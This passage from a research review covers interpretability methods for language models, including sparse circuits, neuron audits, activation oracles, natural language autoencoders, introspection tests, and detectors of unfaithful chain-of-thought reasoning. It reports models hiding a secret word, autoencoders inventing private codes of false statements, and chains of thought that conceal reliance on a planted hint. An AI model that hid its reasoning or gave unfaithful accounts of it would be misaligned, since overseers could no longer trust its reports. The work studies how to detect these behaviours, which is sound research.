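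Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders did. Its parts were about as interpretable, and it showed less feature splitting. The method also works on attention layers, where they found single functions spread over several heads. In a proof of concept, they used what they had learned to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons. The model is tiny by current standards, and training the decomposition requires many runs of the network, so the compute needed for a large model is an open problem.

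### Training models to have small circuits

Another approach is to train models that are easier to decompose. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described transformers they had trained with nearly all weights fixed at zero, about 999 out of 1,000 in the most extreme case. A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so it can't easily mix many concepts.

They tested the models on simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform it when they mean-ablated everything else. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

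The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. In the first layer, one neuron detects whether a token is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends from the last position to the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the last position.

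Another circuit tracks how deeply nested a list is by averaging over the opening brackets in the text. This suggested that a long text would dilute the signal, and the researchers used that to make the model fail. Because they predicted the failure from the circuit, their explanation seems to be more than a plausible story about the model's behaviour.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They suggested training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between their activations, so that the sparse model could help explain parts of the dense one. For now, weight sparsity is better suited to studying what circuits can look like than to building competitive models.

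### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Researchers disagree about whether these methods can lead to a detailed understanding of large models. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs. The team had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe, and tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on types of prompt absent from its training data. Classifiers that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new types.

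The team explained its wider change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues. They had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and felt they had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. Perfect reconstruction would be valuable, but nobody could say how useful a somewhat smaller error was. They now judge methods by performance on concrete tasks and consider near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach, though they don't rule it out. They still recommend SAEs for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

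A commenter on the post objected that nobody can predict the uses of a major scientific discovery, so focusing on measurable tasks may steer researchers away from such discoveries. The negative results are narrower than either position, showing only that SAE features classify worse than probes trained on labelled data. They provide little evidence about how well features work in a graph.

### Whether neurons were legible all along

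In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. He had earlier helped establish the opposite view. In 2020 he and others described a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, which became a standard example of superposition.

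*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he now thinks both examples were misread. He attributes the cat and car neuron to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also says that later layers never recombine the dog neurons to recover the car, so the car isn't hidden in them. He retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to the architecture but the same size and data, and 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

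Cammarata's explanation for most remaining cases is that neurons grow by adding related meanings. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated the number of jobs for each "pole", meaning either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron:

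| Result of the audit | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, by its most generous measure. Better tools account for some of the difference between the figures, but the definition of a job also matters, because almost any neuron has one job if the label is broad enough. Cammarata says the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

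Even if the audit is right, the rest of the model still has superposition. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap no matter how clear each neuron's role is.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Potts also criticises SAEs, arguing in *Methodological disaster zone* that they do worse than simple baselines on a standard benchmark. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' computation. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's measure different things, since someone could label every neuron correctly and still not know how a million of them combine to write a proof.

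### Tests of the claim about neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which splits its MLPs into experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' neurons on each run, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions predicted its behaviour.

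Given only the neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values a model had guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

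Bushnaq's point about loss also applies here. If the intact model has a loss of 2.0, a rise of 2.9% would correspond to training with about a third of the compute, based on the scaling curve that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022. The neurons that Tigges and colleagues switched off are weak, but some of what they do could matter for difficult tasks.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for two unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They used the J-lens to read the neurons' output, and the result depends on how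 one reads it, since a shared name isn't quite a shared concept.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found much the same with SAE features.

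The measurements by Tigges and colleagues come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the loss to rise by 2.9% each time. In all four model families that don't use a mixture-of-experts architecture, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. So an explanation of a single prediction has to cover more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

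## Having language models describe activations in words

Even when every neuron or feature has a clear label, someone still has to work out what hundreds of them represent together at one position. Researchers have begun training language models to do this. These models take an activation as part of their input and describe it in ordinary sentences or answer questions about it.

### Activation oracles

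Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer questions about that model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and a placeholder token. At the placeholder's position, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the oracle's residual stream after an early layer. They scale it to match the length of the vector $h$ that is already there:

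$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle doesn't receive the text that the original model was reading, so it has to get the answer from $v$ or guess. It learned from about a million examples with known answers. These were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the tokens just before or after the activation's position.

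One test used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B that gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles' answers are often too vague to check, and that oracles make things up when pressed for details. It attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the text near the activation and paraphrases it. But text inversion can't explain all the results. Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about fictional people, then gave them only a person's name. Oracles could state facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude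 Haiku 3.5. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training oracles on questions that text inversion doesn't answer.

Oracles can only learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. A question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian may say yes because that sounds plausible.

### The natural language autoencoder

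In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor turns $z$ back into an activation. Training minimises the average squared error

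$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{mean}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of English in place of the list of active features. It works as follows:

1. The researchers record $h$ at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
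2. The verbalizer, a copy of the model, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer where $h$ came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its last activation into an estimate of $h$.
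4. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer's output consists of sampled words, so the error can't pass back through them as a derivative. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

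An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense in the second step because it has never received a middle-layer activation as an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarize the information a language model would need to predict the next word. They then trained both parts on pairs of these summaries and the matching activations. This warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

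The loss does not require the text to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from the initial style prevent this. To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, reordered their passages and translated them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relies on meaning rather than exact wording.

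### Wrong details on the right theme

NLA descriptions often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. For a text about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of annals that the text didn't name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the original text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

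| What the claim is about | Share supported by the text |
|---|---|
| Theme | 64% |
| A named person, place or thing | 28% |
| A specific detail | 24% |

The researchers described the last ten positions of each text separately and found that claims that recurred across positions were more likely to be true. If all ten descriptions mention Korean court records but each names a different king, a reader has reason to trust the mention of court records but not the kings' names. Mistakes can recur too, so repetition is useful evidence but doesn't prove a claim.

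The reconstructor provides a weaker check. Deleting a true claim from a description usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All these checks apply to claims about what the text says. Claims that the model is planning something or suspects it is being tested can't be checked against the text, and they might be wrong at a different rate.

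### Whether good reconstruction implies a true description

The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training while the FVE rose. If false claims hurt reconstruction, the rate should have fallen as the NLAs improved.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on particular claims by replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative in descriptions from a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a clear difference to the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the reconstruction responds only weakly to such changes. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, the method identified the topic only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the whole description did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction. The reconstruction score therefore seems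 to depend on the general subject and hardly at all on details.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories, where he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which were false statements that helped the reconstructor. A verbalizer might write "red" whenever an object is blue, and the reconstructor could learn to correct for it. A reconstructor trained separately couldn't use these codes. The paraphrasing test might not expose them, because a paraphrase of "the red mirror" would still describe the mirror as red.

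*How robust are natural language autoencoders* warm-started an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Final share of claims that fit the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, though one makes ten times as many claims that fit the text. Even with the normal warm start, reinforcement learning reduced the share of such claims from 21% to 7.6%. The false descriptions probably still allowed good reconstruction partly because they quoted the last word correctly. An NLA trained to write only the passage about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have been related to the truth in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to decode.

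Reinforcement learning did remove irrelevant material. When every warm-start description ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. These experiments used a small model. The NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more accurate claims but has an FVE of only 0.61, so ranking the two NLAs by reconstruction would put the less accurate one first.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description only has to distinguish an activation from others to reconstruct it. A library's shelf number similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. Good reconstruction therefore shows that the text contains enough information for this particular reconstructor, but not that its statements are true.

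Descriptions can still contain correct information that appears nowhere in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave NLAs the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and those of the model it came from. For most of the models tested, the descriptions included the secret word.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA output for themes and testing the resulting hypotheses by other means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company uses NLAs this way before releasing models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the verbalizer is a full language model, so it can infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence. Each NLA reads only one layer. Some information, such as the trigger of a backdoor, may also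 be hard for any model to put into words. Because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, describing every position is impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### A planned rhyme, seen with three methods

A model writing a rhyming couplet can look for a rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line, or choose the rhyming word first and write the line to end with it. Researchers have looked for the second strategy in three Claude models.

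Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active at the end of that line, before the model started writing the next.

The J-lens shows something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the first line ends in "night", and the lens shows "fight" at the start of the second. The model then writes "Prepared to face the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme influences an earlier word in the line. Nanda tried and failed to find rhyme planning in Qwen 3.6 27B, so the evidence from the lens may not carry over to other models.

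For Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot. The NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the reconstructor on both versions of the text. The difference between the two results, $\Delta$, is a direction from one plan to the other, which they added to the activation at the line break:

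$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

| Method | Model | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Which features lead to the plan and which ones use it |
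| J-lens swap | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Evidence that the plan changes words before the rhyme |
| Edited NLA description | Claude Opus 4.6 | A way to find the plan and change several related ideas by editing text |

These results come from different models, so they don't all confirm the same computation. A further test on Haiku 3.5 comes closest to confirming the same one. The researchers trained an NLA at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan, then replaced the whole activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the edited text. The model then consistently produced "mouse". The same replacement had no effect in Opus 4.6, perhaps because the plan is in another layer or spread over several positions.

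The word "mouse" appears in the edited description, so the added vector may simply make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. In the NLA's descriptions, the researchers replaced statements that even numbers are rewarded with statements that they are penalised. Adding the resulting vector at one token made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

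Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state affects the choice, but note that the state could instead be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The model's original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

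### Models reporting on their own states

A verbalizer is a separately trained copy that reads another model's activations, but researchers can also ask the original model about its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey of Anthropic injected known concepts into Claude models' activations so that he could check their answers. He told the models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. The injected vector for a concept was the activation at the end of "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, minus the average activation for other words.

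When Lindsey injected a vector for "all caps", Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and identified it. He counted a trial as successful only if the model said it noticed something, named the concept, did so before its own text could have revealed the concept, and stayed coherent. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four conditions in about 20% of trials. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), there were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey warned that anything else in these reports, such as how the thought felt, might be confabulated.

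If a model says "yes" when asked whether a concept was injected into its activations, that alone is poor evidence that it detected the injection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, injections made "yes" more likely even in reply to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. This bias fully explained the apparent detection. Trials without an injection can't reveal the bias, because the injection causes it. Asking where the injection happened avoids this problem. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three small open models located an injection among ten positions more often than the 10% expected by chance. However, a model can locate an injection without recognising the concept, and models are much better at detecting an intervention than at identifying it.

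Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Sonnet 4.5 could identify a concept injected into its activations. They started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. Without an injection, its most likely guess was "elephant". When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the activations on the user's message, the model named lightning. The word didn't appear earlier in the answer, so the vector wasn't just making the model say "lightning" wherever it could.

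The earlier experiment in which the model thought of an item and named it shows which part of a representation such reports depend on. Besides the two parts of each concept vector, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens vectors themselves, and they repeated one swap with the J-space held fixed:

| What they swapped | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
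| The rest | 5% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-lens components held at their original values | 0% |

Similarly, injecting the J-space part led to nearly as many correct reports as injecting the J-lens vectors, while injecting the rest led to few, even at several times the strength. A model may therefore be able to report only a small part of how it represents a concept, which would limit what we can learn by asking it.

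Lindsey's original result has not replicated on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the large open model closest to his setting. A replication attempt had no successes in 400 trials with injections and no false alarms in 80 trials without them. At low injection strengths, the model wrote normally but didn't name the concept, while at high strengths it named the concept in text that made no sense. The replication used 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt. A model with a 20% success rate at one of these combinations would fail all 20 trials only about 1% of the time, but a much lower rate could have gone unnoticed.

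One proposed explanation is that Anthropic's post-training, perhaps the way it shapes the assistant's character, produces an ability that Meta's doesn't. Size could also explain the difference, since Opus may have more than 405 billion parameters. Or the replication may have failed for technical reasons, since it tested only two concepts, used lower numerical precision and injected the concepts with different code.

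It is also possible that Llama detects the injection internally but doesn't report it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found this in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied any injection, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a possible cause, "gate" features that control whether evidence of an injection reaches the output. Suppressing these features made detection more frequent. Nobody has checked whether Llama 3.1 405B has similar features.

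## Computation that continues across generated tokens

Most of the methods described so far explain a single pass, from a prompt to the next token. Current models often write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, and each token requires another pass. Explaining such an answer also requires knowing how the text the model wrote before it contributed to it.

### The way back to the first layer

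When a pass ends at position $t$, the system samples a token and looks up its embedding, which starts the next position:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_{L,t}), \qquad h_{0,t+1} = W_E\, x_{t+1}$$

In a standard transformer, a result from the last layer can enter the first layer at the next position only through the generated token. Attention lets later positions read earlier ones, but it passes results only to higher layers. A model with $L$ layers that writes $n$ tokens before its answer can therefore chain up to $(n+1)L$ layers of computation, which is 671 for a 61-layer model that writes ten tokens.

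This route carries little information. With a vocabulary of 128K tokens, one token holds at most 17 bits, while the vector it came from has thousands of entries. Sampling also commits the text to one option. If the model gives "21" a probability of 60% and "22" a probability of 40%, only the sampled token enters the first layer, and the rest of the text builds on it.

### One sum, silent and written

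When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing out the steps, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. A longer calculation would have to fit more steps into the same number of layers.

Suppose the model writes the steps out instead:

1. In the pass that produces "21", it needs only the first addition.
2. The token "21" enters the first layer at the next position. Every layer there can use it, and every layer at later positions can reach it through attention. The multiplication can therefore happen early in the network, and the model writes "42".
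3. The same happens with "42", so the last addition also has the full depth available.

The model may write "21" without using it, and instead work out the whole sum internally. One test is to change the written "21" to "22" and let the model continue. It should answer 51 if it relies on the written "22", and 49 if it relies on the original numbers. An answer of 49 is harder to interpret, because the model could also reach it by correcting the changed number.

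*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that the generated text matters. Ablating the J-space reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, far less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

But the ablation's design may exaggerate the difference, because it does not remove the intact model's most likely next tokens. Just before the model writes "21", that number is almost certainly one of them. In a direct answer the model is never about to write "21", so the ablation can remove it.

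### Which written steps matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual sentences in a chain of thought affect the answer. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer reasoning model from DeepSeek. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems, picked ten problems that it solved in 25–75% of attempts, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens.

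Earlier studies had often interrupted a model partway through its reasoning and made it answer at once. When Bogdan and colleagues did this after every sentence, sentences with calculations changed the answer most. But an earlier sentence may have already determined that the model would do the calculation. If the model writes that it will convert a number to decimal, it will do the conversion sooner or later. Interrupting the model right after that sentence misses the sentence's influence, because the model hasn't worked out the answer yet.

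They therefore let the model finish. For each sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that restarted just before it, so that the model wrote some other sentence $T$ in its place. They discarded the restarts in which $T$ meant much the same as $S$, and compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid T)\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer}\mid S)\,\big]$$

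The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. If the right answer appears in 90% of continuations with $S$ and 30% without it, and all the others give the same wrong answer, the importance is 1.03. If the right answer instead appears in 85% of continuations without $S$, the importance is only 0.01.

By this measure, sentences that make a plan or express doubt, such as those that begin with "Wait", mattered more than calculations and recalled facts. Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences.

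In one of the problems, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits except the first 6, which is 110 without its leading zero. The model started towards 20, which counts that zero, and its chances of ending up with the right answer declined steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it switched to converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chances jumped. The importance of this sentence did not show up when the model was forced to answer immediately.

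Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the model for signs of which sentences were important. They averaged each head's attention weights between pairs of sentences and searched for heads that concentrate on a few sentences far back in the text, which they called receiver heads. Heads that did this on one half of the problems tended to do it on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 most concentrated heads tended to focus on the same sentences, although their average correlation of 0.60 was not far above the 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. The 16 heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and least to calculations. Removing receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did.

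Attention weights don't establish influence, so the researchers also blocked attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and measured how much the predictions in each later sentence changed. In the hexadecimal problem, this linked the decision to recheck the 20 (sentence 12) to the statement that the two answers disagreed (sentence 43), and linked both to the explanation of the discrepancy (sentences 65 and 66).

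The measures agree only loosely. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads had somewhat larger effects when resampled, with a rank correlation of 0.22. The effects of blocking attention correlated with those of resampling at 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects, which blocking tries to exclude. Blocking also puts the model into a state that never otherwise occurs, and the attention a sentence receives depends partly on its place in the text.

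The choice of problems also affects the scores. On a problem that the model nearly always solves, hardly any sentence can change the distribution of answers. The model may have several ways to reach the answer, and resampling a sentence may remove only one of them. A low score can therefore mean that the model used the sentence but would have reached the same answer without it.

### Whether the model used the reasoning it wrote

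A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. Nobody can measure faithfulness directly in a large model, so studies that train a detector need a substitute label. Three recent detectors use evidence from inside the model, each with a different label.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, labelled steps as correct or incorrect. They replaced the MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built an attribution graph for each reasoning step. They then summarised each graph by properties such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and the density of the links, and trained a classifier on these summaries. A program checked the steps for arithmetic and Boolean expressions, while a larger Llama model judged those for GSM8K. The baselines included probes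 on the activations and several measures of the model's uncertainty. The first two columns of figures give the AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Task | Attribution graphs | Best baseline | Correct steps flagged when the graphs catch 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| Boolean expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods miss, but on the last two tasks the detector would raise far too many false alarms to be useful. It also generalized poorly to other kinds of task. A detector trained on arithmetic reached only 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on Boolean expressions did worse than chance there. Training on all three tasks together largely solved this.

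In one case, Zhao and colleagues also used the graph to correct an error. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then 7 × 14 = 98, without first adding the 7. The graph of this step showed that a multiplication feature in the last layer was unusually active. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

The example also shows why the correctness of a model's reasoning is a poor test of whether that reasoning is faithful. Before the repair, the model added 7 to its 98 and answered 105, so its answer followed from its reasoning even though the reasoning was wrong. A model can also write a correct derivation of an answer it reached another way.

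*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements of faithfulness from the FaithCoT-Bench collection. The annotators looked mainly for post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps justify an answer that was already settled, and spurious chains, in which each step sounds sensible but the steps don't properly connect the question with the answer.

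Their detector makes two graphs of the same chain of thought, each with one node per sentence. In the first graph, each node summarises the attribution graph for a few informative tokens in the sentence. In the second, each node is the average activation over the sentence at a middle layer. The detector measures the distance between the two graphs and treats a large distance as a sign of unfaithfulness.

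On chains from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it was right 69% of the time on logic questions (LogiQA), compared with 57.5% for the best baseline. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 68% for the best baseline, the method of Zhao and colleagues retrained on the new labels. Its accuracies on algebra (AQuA) and biomedical questions (HLE-Bio) were 77% and 78%, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which dataset.

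Always answering "faithful" would match these accuracies fairly closely on FaithCoT-Bench as a whole, where 68% of the LogiQA chains and 77% of the AQuA chains count as faithful. The proportions may be different for the chains from this one model. The detector's F1 score for LogiQA was 61%, which it couldn't have reached that way.

The distance is also only indirect evidence of unfaithfulness. Training increases it for chains that people labelled unfaithful and decreases it for the others, so a large distance shows that a chain resembles the ones labelled unfaithful. The annotators could judge only from the text.

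*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the J-lens to detect whether a chain of thought is faithful. The researchers divided each chain into five stages. For every stage and layer, they averaged the difference between activations on faithful and unfaithful answers to the same question, and chose the tokens whose J-lens vectors best matched this difference as "anchors". A linear classifier then judged whether new chains were faithful, based on how strongly their activations aligned with the anchors and how this alignment changed across layers and stages. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were typical of faithful chains.

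Besides FaithCoT-Bench, they used BonaFide, whose labels have a firmer basis. Each BonaFide prompt contains a misleading hint, and the dataset keeps only cases where the model's answer followed it. A chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and as unfaithful if it omits the hint or invents another source for the answer. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing gives 0.5. The activations came from Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

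| Dataset | J-lens features | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 0.85 | 0.82 (probe at the last token) |
| AQuA | 0.77 | 0.73 (probe at the last token) |
| LogiQA | 0.72 | 0.71 (tracking the answer's probability) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.77 | 0.73 (probe at a middle token) |
| HLE-Bio | 0.64 | 0.55 (change in the answer's probability) |

The J-lens features averaged 0.749, and the best single baseline averaged 0.655. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the averages were 0.737 and 0.644. The lead is smaller when the features are compared with the best baseline for each dataset, as the table shows. Language models that judged the text alone did much worse, but they had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge might do better.

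A more serious problem is that, for most chains, the detector had no access to the computation of the model that wrote them. Wang and colleagues gave finished chains to Qwen or Llama to read in a single pass. Ten different models had written the chains in BonaFide, and four had written those in FaithCoT-Bench, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The detector must therefore be picking up differences in the text through the activations of the model reading it. In BonaFide, one such difference could be whether the chain mentions the hint, since only faithful chains do. The results show that J-lens features classify such texts well, but they provide little evidence about whether the internal computation and the written reasoning diverged.

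An intervention such as changing "21" to "22" tests that relation more directly. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues ran such tests by shortening, paraphrasing or corrupting a model's reasoning and observing the answer. When Shen and colleagues used such tests as baselines, the results varied widely between datasets. Inserting mistakes identified unfaithful chains with 72% accuracy on AQuA and 46% on HLE-Bio. People labeled the chains by reading the text, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from errors in the tests.

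### More work without written steps

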